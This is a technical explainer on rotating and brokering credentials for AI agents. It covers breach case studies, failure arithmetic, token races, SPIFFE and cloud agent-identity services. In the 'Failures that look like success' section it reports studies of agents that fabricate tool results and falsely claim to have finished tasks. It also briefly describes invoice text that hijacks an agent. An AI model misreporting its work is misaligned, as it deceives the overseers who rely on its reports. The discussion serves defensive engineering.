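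Revoking Drift's tokens could not bring back data that the attackers had already copied, and that data contained more credentials. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers searched it for AWS access keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. People often paste these into support requests. The revocation did not disable these credentials, so each customer had to search its own records and replace any it found.

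The revocation also didn't cover other connections. On 20 August, Salesloft told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them. On 28 August, Google found that the attackers had also stolen email tokens, which they had first used on 9 August. Salesloft later replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. But Clari/Salesloft told customers who had connected Drift with API keys to revoke those keys themselves at each outside service.

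Customers also lost service. Administrators had to reconnect Drift to Salesforce by hand, and Salesforce then disabled its connections to Salesloft's other products as a precaution. It restored those connections on 7 September but kept Drift disconnected, according to Salesforce Ben. Drift itself was offline for 11 days.

Regular rotation might have interrupted the attack earlier. The attackers had access for 139 days before the first known export from Salesforce, so a 90-day schedule would have replaced any key they copied in March. But they had also added a guest user and set up automated workflows in the GitHub account, and either could have survived a key change. Anyone who still had access could also have copied the new keys. In September 2025, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers first got into the GitHub account, and Salesloft's published timeline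 doesn't include the date the OAuth tokens were stolen.

Restricting which IP addresses could use the tokens would probably have helped more. Drift's legitimate traffic came from a known list of addresses, while much of the attackers' traffic came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A Salesforce system that accepted Drift's tokens only from the listed addresses would have refused the Tor requests, even though the tokens were still valid.

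## Why frequent rotation is hard to keep up across many agents

Rotating the mail key every week is manageable because only two programs use it, and the company knows which two. Suppose the company later runs 40 agents, each with five stored secrets for outside services such as banks and archives. These numbers and the failure rate below are invented. Rotating every secret once then takes 200 updates, and in each one the agent has to receive the new secret before anyone disables the old one.

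If each update has an independent 0.5% chance of failing, the company should expect one failure per round (200 × 0.005). The chance of at least one is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

| Schedule | Updates in 30 days | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 200 | 1 | 63% |
| Weekly | About 860 | 4.3 | 99% |
| Daily | 6,000 | 30 | Practically certain |

To rotate daily with only one failure a month, the company would have to cut the failure rate to one in 6,000 rotations. Failures tend to happen at the same time, for example when the secrets manager is down for ten minutes. This doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it causes occasional large outages instead of regular small faults.

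If the 40 agents shared five secrets instead of using 200 separate ones, rotation would still take 200 updates, because each agent would have to switch to all five new keys. Sharing also means the company can't safely disable an old key until all 40 agents have the new one. For each key, there is an 18% chance that at least one agent doesn't get it. The company then has to either break that agent or leave the old key active, which would let anyone who had stolen it keep using it.

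### Copies that nobody has listed

The calculation assumes the company knows where each secret is. In practice, a developer may have put the mail key in a settings file for a test, built it into a container image, or pasted it into a chat message to help a colleague. Rotating the key makes all these copies useless, which stops a thief from using one but also breaks any forgotten program that depends on one.

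For its annual report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian analyzed data that malware called Shai-Hulud 2 had collected from 6,943 computers. The company, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell settings, build outputs and tool caches. Most of the machines were build servers, so a container that runs a single agent may well hold fewer copies.

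Keys inside container images are especially hard to rotate, because changing one means building and deploying the image again. GitGuardian found secrets in 18% of the images it scanned, but those images came from registries accidentally left open to the internet, whose owners were probably less careful than most. Among its customers, 28% of the leaks it recorded in 2025 were entirely outside code, in chat, tickets and documents. Only 4% were both in code and outside it, so a company that searches only its code will miss many leaks.

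Agents add to the places a team must search for secrets when it rotates them. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in settings files for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, and 2,117 of them worked. It partly blames setup guides that tell users to put the key in the file. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, can also write secrets into code. In 2025, 3.2% of public code changes made with Claude Code exposed a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public code changes, though the gap had closed by December.

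A partial remedy is to have every program fetch the secret from one store each time it needs it, so that the store's log shows which programs use it. But a program that has its own copy won't appear in that log, and the company has to look for it in the outside service's records.

### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

In October 2023, attackers broke into Okta, which handles logins for other companies, and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites. Cloudflare meant to rotate all of those credentials. That month, in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues credited Cloudflare's quick response with containing the incident.

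Cloudflare failed to rotate four credentials out of thousands: an access token and three service accounts. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas write in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that this happened because the company wrongly believed the credentials were unused. Two of the four belonged to outside products connected to Cloudflare's systems.

The attackers started trying the credentials on 14 November, four weeks after the theft. The next day, they used the token to get through Cloudflare's gateway, then used a service account for the Smartsheet application to get into the internal wiki and the bug database, where the account had administrator rights. On 16 November they created an ordinary-looking user account to keep their access if Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet one. They read 202 wiki pages and 36 tickets, some of them about rotating secrets and Cloudflare's response to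 the Okta theft. They also gathered 76 code repositories on a server they controlled, and Cloudflare treated these as stolen.

An automated alert exposed the attackers on 23 November, after they added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group. Cloudflare disabled the account 35 minutes later and had shut the attackers out by the next day. It found no sign that they had reached customer data or its global network. Cloudflare rotated all its production credentials, more than 5,000, only after this intrusion. The work occupied much of its technical staff until 5 January.

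Cloudflare missed at most 0.2% of the credentials, assuming "thousands" meant at least 2,000. That is less than half the failure rate in the invented example, but the attackers still got in because they needed only a few working credentials.

A company that believes a credential is unused has good reason to disable it at once. This will break a program only if the credential is still in use, and the company will then find out who was using it.

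### Tasks that outlast their credentials

Temporary credentials avoid most of the trouble with copies, but a long task can outlast them. Suppose an agent spends six hours matching a year of invoices against bank statements. With one-hour credentials, it needs five renewals after the first set. If the orchestrator and a helper also need credentials for the whole six hours, the chain needs 15. This is how the risk grows if 0.5% of renewals fail and nothing retries them:

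| Credentials last | One agent: renewals | Chance that one fails | Three agents: renewals | Chance that one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 2.5% | 15 | 7% |
| 15 minutes | 23 | 11% | 69 | 29% |

Retrying helps a great deal with temporary faults. It doesn't help if someone has changed the role's trust policy during the task.

The company can't always use longer-lived credentials. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* gives a maximum of 12 hours for a role that a program assumes directly, if the role's settings allow it. The issuer of task credentials is limited to one hour because it uses one role's credentials to assume another, which AWS calls role chaining. AWS exempts applications that run on its EC2 virtual machines and get their role through the machine's instance profile. If a program requests a longer chained session, AWS rejects the request instead of shortening the session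 to an hour.

This limit affected GitLab, which makes software for storing and building code. Its *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* describes build jobs that couldn't upload files to a cache if their timeout was longer than an hour, because the software requested a longer session than AWS permits. The fix was to request an hour at most. Spacelift, which automates changes to cloud systems, instead recommends in *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* that the machine doing the work assume the role itself, which removes a step from the chain.

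AWS automatically renews only a role's own credentials, and a program that needs a session policy or session tags has to assume the role again. So the credentials that the issuer creates for invoice 1047 don't renew automatically. The company has to write the renewal code and decide when to refuse a renewal. If the issuer renews credentials whenever the agent requests it, an attacker who controls the agent can keep renewing its 15-minute credentials all day. The issuer should check before each renewal that the task is still open and hasn't exceeded a maximum total time.

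Clients usually renew tokens a little early so that requests don't fail midway, but this can lead to too many refreshes. Claude Code used to refresh five-minute tokens before every request, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, probably because it treated any token with a few minutes left as about to expire. It now uses such tokens for half their lifetime. The new token also has to reach the code that makes the calls. In *Cursor does not refresh OAuth access tokens for MCP Servers*, a user of that coding tool reports that the logs showed a successful refresh every five minutes while the tools kept sending an expired token.

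### Agents that share a refresh token

Some OAuth servers replace a refresh token every time a program uses it. RFC 9700, the OAuth security guidance from the internet standards body IETF, requires servers to be able to detect stolen refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as an app on a user's laptop. Replacing the token at each use is one of the two methods it allows.

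The server keeps a record of the refresh tokens it has replaced. If a thief copies a refresh token and both the thief and the real client use it, one of them will present a token that the server has already replaced. The server can't determine which one did, so it revokes the active token. This shuts out the thief, but the real client has to get authorization again.

Two honest agents that share a token can set off the same alarm:

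1. The document reader and the finance assistant share a login to the invoice archive. Their access token expires at 10:00, and both have a copy of refresh token R1.
2. Just before 10:00, both prepare to renew.
3. The reader sends R1 and receives a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. The server invalidates R1.
4. Half a second later, the assistant sends R1.
5. The server detects the reuse and revokes R2.
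6. Neither agent can renew again until an employee logs in.

Agents that share an access token also share its expiry time, so they tend to renew at the same moment. The cause of a failure can also be hard to find afterwards. The guidance is for servers to revoke the refresh token, but it doesn't mention access tokens already issued. An agent might therefore work normally for another hour before it fails.

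Such races have been hard to eliminate even within one product, Claude Code. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude*, a list from a vendor of MCP software, includes a February 2026 fix for several copies of the program refreshing at once. Two more fixes followed in April, and a May release fixed lost refresh tokens that had forced some users to log in again every day. Another May release, listed in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.133*, fixed parallel sessions that all stopped working after a race wiped their shared credentials. The server wasn't responsible for one of the April bugs, in which the program could overwrite a new token with another one on the user's own computer. Aident's *Claude Code MCP Unauthorized*, a vendor's blog post from August, cites a user report of the same pattern in later versions, though that is weak evidence.

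There are several remedies, each with a drawback. WorkOS, which sells login software, recommends a conditional write in *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026). A conditional write saves a token only if the stored one hasn't changed since the program read it. This prevents overwriting, but if the program writes only after refreshing, the server has already received R1 twice. The company running the agents could instead let one program do all the refreshing and give the agents only access tokens, but all of them would then depend on that program. A server can also accept a replaced token for a short time, which WorkOS calls a replay grace period in *Session resilience*, but a thief who uses the token within that period may go undetected.

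The other method in the IETF's guidance is to bind the refresh token cryptographically to one instance of the client, so the server doesn't have to replace it at every use. The company can also have an employee authorize each agent separately. The agents then don't compete to use the same refresh token, but someone has to approve 40 logins instead of one.

### Failures that look like success

When a mail service rejects an old key, an ordinary program usually stops with an error. In an agent, the model receives the error as text and may try again, look for another tool, or carry on as if the message had been sent.

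Researchers have studied how agents respond to failed tools, but none of the studies below tested expired credentials. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents keep repeating calls that can't succeed, drift from the task, or make up a result. It argues that studying this requires realistic errors, such as a permission denial from the operating system, because the content of the error affects what the agent does.

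In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The main factor was whether the tool's response clearly signalled the failure. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly. None of the nine production-framework prompts audited in the study included instructions for handling a tool failure.

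Many services return the standard HTTP code 401 when they reject a credential, but some return 200, the code for success, and describe the error in the response text. Anthropic's changelog describes a bug with servers that report errors this way, such as Slack's, in which Claude Code never asked users to log in again after a refresh token had expired.

A response may also contain no error. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent a search service two versions of a query. The version with "vp" returned 28,417 records and the one with "vice_president" returned none, both with code 200. An agent can't tell from the second response whether there are no such records or the service didn't recognize the term. The cause here was the query's wording, not an expired key, but an agent would face the same ambiguity if a tool turned a rejected login into an empty list.

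Agents also claim to have finished work that they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the system on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that announce when they are done, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models within each of the study's two benchmarks.

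Warning the agent doesn't always help. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents received a count from a faulty search with a warning that the result had failed a check, and they still reported the count in 64.4% of those runs. Unlike the agents that reported honestly in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, these agents had a plausible number to report, and agents may be more likely to admit that they have no answer than to discard one. The outcome depended much less on the model when the surrounding code decided what to do with a failed result.

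These results are another reason to keep retries in the mail tool's code, which can fetch the current key, try once more, and then stop the task and alert a person. Repeated retries help when a server is busy but not when a credential has expired. Claude Code used to retry for minutes when Google Cloud credentials had expired, but since August it fails within seconds, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.228*. The company should also compare the number of new invoices in the ledger with the number of messages the mail service accepted each day. That check would catch a missing confirmation even if both the tool and the agent reported success.

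### Services that need a person

Some outside services have no API for creating keys, so someone has to log in to a website, create the key there and copy it into the secrets manager. If this takes ten minutes and ten of the company's 200 secrets require it, monthly rotation takes less than two hours a month, but daily rotation takes 50 hours.

It is unclear how many services work this way. The nearest figure comes from GitGuardian (2026), which found that for about 46% of critical secrets, the vendor provides no way to check whether they still work. A service that lacks a mechanism for checking keys may well also lack one for replacing them.

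For these keys, the company can accept a slower schedule and limit the damage in other ways, such as restricting which addresses can use them. It can also require automatic key replacement when choosing a new supplier.

### Keys without an owner

Suppose a sales team builds an agent for a three-month trial, and the developer leaves while the agent keeps running. The security team later finds the agent's key in a log. Nobody knows what the key is for or what would stop working without it, so leaving it alone feels safer than replacing it.

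GitGuardian has measured how long leaked secrets keep working. It took secrets that it had found on public GitHub and confirmed as valid in 2022, and tested them again. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and 64% in January 2026. Its figures for later leaks are higher still:

| Year of the leak | Share still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

If secrets from different years behave alike, owners who don't replace a leaked secret fairly soon mostly never do.

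GitGuardian profits from concern about leaks, and its sample covers only public code and secrets that it could test. The company estimates that about 10% of working secrets are inherently low-impact, for example because they open only a test system. It says leaked secrets keep working because teams are afraid of causing outages. That is plausible, but retesting a key can't establish why it still works. Some owners may have abandoned the project or never noticed the leak.

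Telling owners about a leak doesn't always help either. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations about leaked private keys for website certificates, and fewer than 10% replied. The certificates were revoked only after the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them, which didn't need the owners' help.

The invoice company could do something similar internally by requiring a named owner and a purpose for each new key, and reassigning the key when its owner leaves. If nobody claims an existing key within two weeks, the security team can disable it and see what fails.

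### How much automation solves

The obvious reply is that people shouldn't be doing this work. A program can make 6,000 updates a month without getting tired and retry the ones that fail. But it handles some of the causes much better than others:

| Cause | Effect of automation |
|---|---|
| Many updates | Removes most of the work and many of the errors |
| Unlisted copies | Updates only the copies it knows about, so the rest fail sooner |
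| Long tasks | Removes the problem if the renewal code works and can refuse a hijacked agent |
| Shared refresh tokens | None by itself, because the refreshing is already automatic |
| Failures that look like success | Finds them sooner if it also checks the agents' results |
| No interface for new keys | None |
| No owner | Can disable unclaimed keys, but someone still has to deal with what breaks |

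Frequent rotation makes unlisted copies of a key fail sooner, which is partly an advantage. If the company rotates a key every day, a forgotten program that uses it breaks within a day of its setup, while the person who wrote it still remembers where the key is. With yearly rotation, that person may have left. This is a good reason to rotate new keys often. But when old keys have unknown copies, turning on automated rotation causes a wave of outages. GitGuardian therefore recommends moving secrets into a central store before automating their rotation.

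Automated rotation can also repeat the same mistake across many agents. According to MintMCP, until July Claude Code's re-authentication function could revoke working credentials before the new login had succeeded, so a failed login left the user without access. A rotation program with that flaw could cut off all 40 agents in one night. The company can limit this risk by rotating the secrets of two or three agents first and checking that they still complete real tasks before rotating the rest.

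Rotating less often also reduces failures, but it gives a thief more time to use a stolen key. Storing fewer secrets reduces failures without that drawback. If the company cut its 200 stored secrets to 20, daily rotation would cause about three failures a month instead of 30, and a stolen key would still stop working just as soon.

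## Agent identities and credential brokers in place of stored secrets

A program needs a stored secret when the service it calls has no other way to identify it. Within a cloud, the platform starts the program and tracks where it runs, so it can identify the program without one. The platform checks the program's environment, issues an identity that lasts for minutes or hours, and replaces it before it expires, so nobody has to copy a key into the program or remember to change it.

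Execution roles and Kubernetes tokens already work roughly like this, each on its own platform. Newer systems give every agent a separate identity, and some issue tokens that don't work if copied to another computer. For outside services that only accept keys, a company can use a credential broker, a trusted service that holds secrets and either gives them to the agent or uses them on its behalf.

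### SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE is an open standard for naming programs and proving their identity across platforms, and SPIRE is software that implements it. They address the "credential zero" problem. A secrets manager can protect the mail key, but the mail sender needs another credential to open the secrets manager, and someone has to store that credential too. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) explains that SPIRE avoids this by checking facts about a program instead of asking it for a secret.

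SPIRE consists of a central server and a helper on each node. (SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it has no language model.) Suppose the invoice company wants to give an identity to `ledger-tool`, the ordinary program that writes rows for the ledger writer. An administrator first registers it:

```
spire-server entry create \
    -parentID spiffe://example.com/ledger-node \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.com/invoices/ledger-tool \
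    -selector k8s:ns:invoice-ledger \
    -selector k8s:sa:ledger-writer \
    -selector k8s:container-name:ledger-tool
```

The second address is the program's new name, and the three selectors are conditions it must meet to get that name. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next:

1. The helper proves which machine it is running on. On an AWS virtual machine, it presents an identity document from AWS, and the server checks the document with AWS. This step is called node attestation.
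2. The server sends the helper the registrations for that machine and signs a certificate for each program on the list.
3. `ledger-tool` asks the helper for its identity through a local connection, without a password or token.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then asks the kubelet about that process's namespace, service account and container. This is workload attestation.
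5. If the answers match the registration, the helper gives `ledger-tool` its identity document, a certificate containing its SPIFFE name, along with the matching private key.

When `ledger-tool` connects to another program, it uses the private key to prove that the certificate is its own, without sending the key over the network. SPIRE can also issue the identity as a signed token, which is useful when a proxy sits between the two programs. But anyone who copies the token can use it until it expires, so Vega recommends certificates where possible. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of five minutes for tokens and one hour for certificates.

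EKS Pod Identity gives every container in a pod the same cloud role. The third selector lets SPIRE tell the containers apart, so the container with the language model can't get the identity of `ledger-tool`.

According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, the helper replaces a certificate halfway through its lifetime. An administrator can instead ask for certificates that outlast a long server outage, but the shortest outage this setting accepts is 24 hours, and it requires certificates that last at least 36:

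| | Default | Set for a 24-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate lasts | 1 hour | 36 hours |
| Helper replaces it after | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| Longest server outage that running programs survive | 30 minutes | 24 hours |
| Average time a stolen certificate and key work | 45 minutes | 30 hours |

The last row applies to a thief who copies both at a random moment and then loses access. Even 30 hours is far less than the 46 days for a key on a 90-day schedule. The server's own signing certificate lasts 24 hours by default and would also need a longer lifetime in the second case.

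SPIFFE only establishes a program's identity. The company still has to write the policies that set what `ledger-tool` may do. Attestation also doesn't detect an agent hijacked by text in an invoice, because the text doesn't change the agent's container or service account.

### Google's certificate-bound tokens

Google's Agent Identity uses SPIFFE names and certificates, but Google runs the servers. Each agent gets its own identity instead of sharing a service agent, which is the default. Google Cloud supports it on Agent Runtime, Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run, a service for running containers. On Agent Runtime, a developer has to select it when creating the agent.

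If the invoice company moved its document reader to Google, its policies would refer to the reader like this:

```
principal://agents.global.org-444455556666.system.id.goog/resources/aiplatform/projects/112233445566/locations/europe-west1/reasoningEngines/READER-ID
```

The first part identifies the company, and the rest is the path to the hosted agent. Nobody can create a long-lived key for this identity, and no other principal can impersonate it. An ordinary service account allows both.

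Google issues the agent a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews it automatically. The certificate makes the agent's access tokens hard to steal:

1. The reader requests an access token, and Google ties the token to the reader's certificate.
2. The reader connects to the storage service and proves that it has the certificate's private key.
3. It sends the token with its request for invoice 1047.
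4. Google checks that the token belongs to the certificate used for the connection. IAM then checks the reader's permissions.

The second step uses mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present certificates. For calls that go through Google's Agent Gateway, the agent also uses DPoP, signing a short proof for each request.

An attacker who copied only the token would fail at the second step. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes the resulting error as a 401 with the message "Context-Aware Access requirements are not met".

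Bound tokens would have helped against AgentCorruption, the attack in which one chat message obtained an agent's AWS credentials, because the attacker couldn't have used the copied credentials from another computer. But an attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need to copy its credentials. If text in an invoice leads the reader to fetch another supplier's file, the request comes from the right place with the right certificate, and Google will accept it if the reader's permissions cover that file.

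The attacker has to keep working through the agent, though, so stopping the agent ends the attack, whereas an ordinary stolen token keeps working until it expires.

Binding also depends on keeping the private key secret. SPIRE gives each program its key, so an attacker who can run code inside the program can copy the key and certificate together. Google states that its default policy makes stolen credentials unusable outside the agent's runtime. The claim is convincing for a token that leaks through a log or an error message. But if an attacker with full control of the runtime could also extract the private key, the key and certificate might work elsewhere for up to 24 hours.

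### Redeployed and deleted agents

The last part of the reader's identity is the ID of the resource that hosts it. If the company deletes the reader and deploys a replacement with the same name and code, Google assigns a new ID. The replacement is a new principal with none of the old reader's grants, so someone has to add them again. The old grants stay in the company's policies until someone removes them.

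Suppose a release script deletes and recreates all four agents every week, and each agent has three grants. The script would have to add 12 grants each time, and after a year the policies would contain 624 grants that refer to deleted agents. These grants don't give anyone access, but they make the policies harder to review. In Kubernetes, by contrast, a new account can pick up the permissions of a deleted one with the same name.

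The company can avoid most of this by updating an existing agent's code, which preserves the agent's resource and therefore its identity. It can also create the identity and set up its permissions before adding the code.

Google also allows one grant to cover every agent in a project, including future ones. It suggests using this for basic needs such as logging and model calls, and granting data access to each agent individually. A project-wide grant for the ledger would give every agent access to it, as with the old shared service agent.

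Separate identities also break systems in which agents share tokens. If the orchestrator passed its token to the reader, Google would reject the reader's requests. A developer can turn off this protection with an environment variable, but Google strongly discourages doing so because it exposes the agent to credential theft. Giving the reader its own grant lets it make requests with the protection still on.

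### Microsoft's blueprints

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft has made generally available, handles credentials differently. An agent identity has its own permissions but, according to Microsoft, no credentials. Those belong to its blueprint, a template from which a company can create many agent identities. If the ledger writer ran on Azure, it would get access in the steps that Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes:

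1. The software running the agent presents the blueprint's credential to Entra ID and names the agent identity it wants to use.
2. Entra ID returns an exchange token for that identity.
3. The software trades the exchange token for an access token to the ledger.
4. The ledger service checks the permissions of the agent identity.

A blueprint can only do this for identities created from it, and each identity has exactly one blueprint.

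This makes rotation much less work. If 40 agents each had a certificate, each round of rotation would require 40 replacements. At a hypothetical failure rate of 0.5% per replacement, the chance that at least one agent lost access would be 18%. A shared blueprint needs only one replacement, which has a 0.5% chance of failing, but a failure would cut off all 40 agents. The expected number of agents cut off is 0.2 per round in both cases.

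Microsoft prefers that the blueprint use a managed identity, whose credentials Azure rotates automatically. If a company uses certificates instead, Microsoft recommends replacing them at least once a year. It advises against the production use of client secrets, which are essentially passwords for programs.

The drawback is that anyone with the blueprint's credential can act as any agent under it. Microsoft acknowledges that a compromised blueprint can affect every agent identity under it. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that an attacker with permission to add a new credential to the blueprint gets the same access without stealing the existing one. The company should therefore restrict that permission as tightly as the permissions of the most powerful agent under the blueprint.

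The damage can also spread between companies. A software vendor can publish a blueprint that its customers use to create agents in their own Entra directories. The vendor's credential then works for all those agents, so anyone who stole it could act as them at every customer. The theft of Drift's tokens in 2025 similarly gave attackers access to many companies through one vendor.

### How many blueprints to create

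Microsoft recommends one blueprint for each trust boundary, meaning a group of programs that an attacker could probably take over together. Agents that share a runtime, files, secrets and a network can share a blueprint. Microsoft's example is three retail agents that one team runs in the same Kubernetes namespace.

The four invoice agents also belong to one team, but the company runs them separately because one reads text from strangers. If the reader's container could use a blueprint shared with the ledger writer, a hijacked reader could request the ledger writer's token. So the reader needs its own blueprint, and the ledger writer should have one too. Giving each of the four agents its own blueprint would save no rotation work compared with four separate certificates, although managed identities would still remove the manual work.

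Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation*, notes from a research project, describes how agents on Google's virtual machines can get Entra identities without a stored secret. The machine's Google token serves as the blueprint's credential. Entra accepts at most 20 such outside credentials per blueprint, so the notes suggest that all the agents on Google's cloud share one Google service account. But any process on a machine can get the machine's token, so any of these agents could request a token for any other agent under the blueprint.

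The connection is also easy to misconfigure. Entra's matching is case-sensitive, and an extra slash at the end of Google's address makes the connection fail. Entra also needs the service account's numeric ID instead of its email address.

### Owners, logs and leftovers

Entra requires every agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose. This addresses keys that nobody owns, as long as someone updates the sponsor when people leave. Microsoft recommends checking every quarter for agents without sponsors. If one agent misbehaves, an administrator can disable only its identity, or disable the blueprint to block every agent created from it.

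Some agents also have a user account, for example because they need a mailbox. Microsoft notes that this account remains after the agent is deleted. It can't sign in, but someone has to delete it manually.

Audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default, according to Microsoft's FAQ, although its planning guide lists distinct audit log entries as an advantage of agent identities. The logs record an agent's actions under the general label for software identities, so an investigator has to look up the ID to tell whether an agent was involved.

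An orchestrator can also create a temporary identity for one job and delete it afterwards, which limits how long a hijacked agent has access. Microsoft warns that creating identities takes an unpredictable amount of time and that creating one per document is impractical at high volume. For individual invoices, temporary credentials limited to one task work better.

### AWS's AgentCore Identity

AgentCore Identity gives each agent an entry in a central directory. AWS says this entry persists across deployment environments, while a Google agent identity belongs to one hosted resource.

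Even with the entry, the document reader still fetches invoices with its execution role's temporary credentials, which aren't bound to its microVM. AWS's agent identities are mainly useful for access to outside services, because they determine which stored credentials an agent can get.

AWS keeps those credentials in a token vault. AWS says that only the combination of agent and user that obtained a credential can access it. The vault can keep an OAuth refresh token and give the agent only a short-lived access token. That should also prevent two agents from using the same refresh token at once, since neither has it.

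AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* states that agents never have direct access to long-term secrets or refresh tokens. This claim is too broad for API keys, because an agent with the `GetResourceApiKey` permission receives the key itself, which is usually a long-term secret. AWS shows how a company can use an IAM policy to limit which agents may request keys, but the company can't control what an agent does with a key afterwards.

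| | Google Agent Identity | Entra Agent ID | AgentCore Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has the agent's cloud permissions | The agent identity | The agent identity, with some permissions inherited from the blueprint | The execution role |
| Credential behind those permissions | The agent's own 24-hour certificate | The blueprint's managed identity, certificate or secret | The role's temporary credentials |
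| What someone who can use that credential reaches | That agent's permissions | The permissions of every agent under the blueprint | The role's permissions, including any vault access |

### Two kinds of credential broker

The mail service recognizes none of these identities and still requires an API key. A credential broker can either give the key to the agent or keep it and make the call itself. agentgateway (2026), a blog post from a project that builds gateways for agents, argues for the second approach. Its argument is that even a short-lived credential is a reusable secret while the agent has it, but an agent behind a gateway has no credential worth stealing.

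The choice affects more than theft:

| | Broker gives the agent the key | Broker makes the call |
|---|---|---|
| Can a hijacked agent copy the key? | Yes | No, unless a response reveals it |
| What can a hijacked agent do at the service? | Anything the key allows | Only what the broker permits |
| Who has to receive a new key after rotation? | Every agent that keeps a copy | The broker |
| What happens if the broker is down? | Agents that already have the key can continue | All calls stop |

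A single product can support both giving an agent a credential and using the credential on its behalf. Google's auth manager lets agents retrieve API keys and OAuth tokens for outside services. When a company combines it with Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the manager encrypts users' credentials and only the gateway can decrypt them, so the agent never sees them. On AWS, an agent can request a key from AgentCore Identity, or AgentCore Gateway can use the key on the agent's behalf. AWS's instructions for coding assistants, which Tessl publishes in its registry, make the gateway the default and direct calls the fallback.

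A gateway doesn't always keep credentials from the agent. AgentCore Gateway's token passthrough option forwards the caller's own token unchanged to the outside service. AWS leaves validation to that service, and an agent that supplied the token still has it.

### A broker for the mail sender

The company could move its mail key behind AgentCore Gateway as follows:

1. An administrator gives the key to the gateway's credential provider and registers the mail service as a tool. The statement program that emails suppliers each month also switches to the gateway.
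2. The administrator removes the mail sender's permission to read the key and lets it call the gateway instead.
3. For invoice 1047, the mail sender calls the tool with the invoice number and a message. It doesn't supply an address.
4. The gateway checks which agent is calling and whether that agent may use the tool.
5. An interceptor, a small function that runs at every tool call, looks up the supplier's address in the company's records and adds it to the request.
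6. The gateway adds the API key and sends the message. The mail sender learns only whether the mail service accepted it.

After testing the broker, the company should rotate the key once, because moving a key into a broker doesn't disable the copies that people left in containers or chat messages. A hijacked agent that finds a copy could use it to call the mail service directly.

The gateway can also work with older services. AWS describes an interceptor that fetches a username and password from Secrets Manager and adds them to the request, without showing them to the agent.

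A hijacked mail sender can no longer steal the key or write to strangers, but it can still send a real supplier a false message, perhaps with a link to a fake payment page. To prevent that, the interceptor could ignore the agent's text and fill in a fixed template. The mail sender would then do so little that an ordinary program could replace it.

A broker makes rotation much easier. If 40 agents share five keys, each round takes five updates instead of 200. Daily rotation would then take 150 updates a month, with fewer than one expected failure at the same 0.5% failure rate. But a failed update would affect every agent that uses the key.

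### One broker for every agent

A broker concentrates access. If 40 agents each have five separate secrets, an attacker who takes over one agent gets five. If a broker holds the secrets and makes the calls, that attacker gets none, but someone who takes over the broker can use all 200. This is usually a good trade, because the broker runs ordinary code and doesn't follow instructions it finds in invoices. It is a bad trade if developers can easily change the broker's code, or if the broker doesn't check which agent sent each request. Without that check, the document reader could get the broker to send mail, which is known as a confused deputy problem.

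The gateway's checks also apply only to traffic that passes through it. AWS warns that when a gateway is placed in front of an agent, a caller who can reach the agent directly avoids every check. The company can use a policy to make the agent accept calls only from the gateway. For outgoing calls, it can use network rules to block the mail sender from reaching the mail service directly.

A broker failure can also stop every agent at once. If the broker is available 99.9% of the time, all 40 agents lose access to their outside services for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Running several copies helps when a machine crashes, but a bad policy change or an expired certificate could still disable every copy at once.

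SPIRE has the same weakness. A company can run several servers, but they share a database. Vega notes that an attacker who compromised this database could register their own programs or add keys to the list that other programs trust. Companies that operate in several regions or clouds can arrange SPIRE servers in layers, so that lower servers keep working when the top one fails. The invoice company has little reason to take this on while all its agents run on one cloud that already provides identities.

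### Root keys

Short-lived certificates need a longer-lived key to sign them. Whoever steals that key can create a valid identity for any program in its trust domain, the set of programs that rely on the same signing authority. Vega recommends several small trust domains instead of one large one, so a stolen signing key affects fewer programs.

Signing keys therefore need rotation too, though software can do most of it. SPIRE's signing key lasts 24 hours by default. Defakto's *Server Key Rotation* gives a 90-day lifetime for the signing keys in its commercial SPIFFE service, which replaces them itself. If a company has SPIRE load its signing key from a file, someone has to protect and replace that file like any other stored secret.

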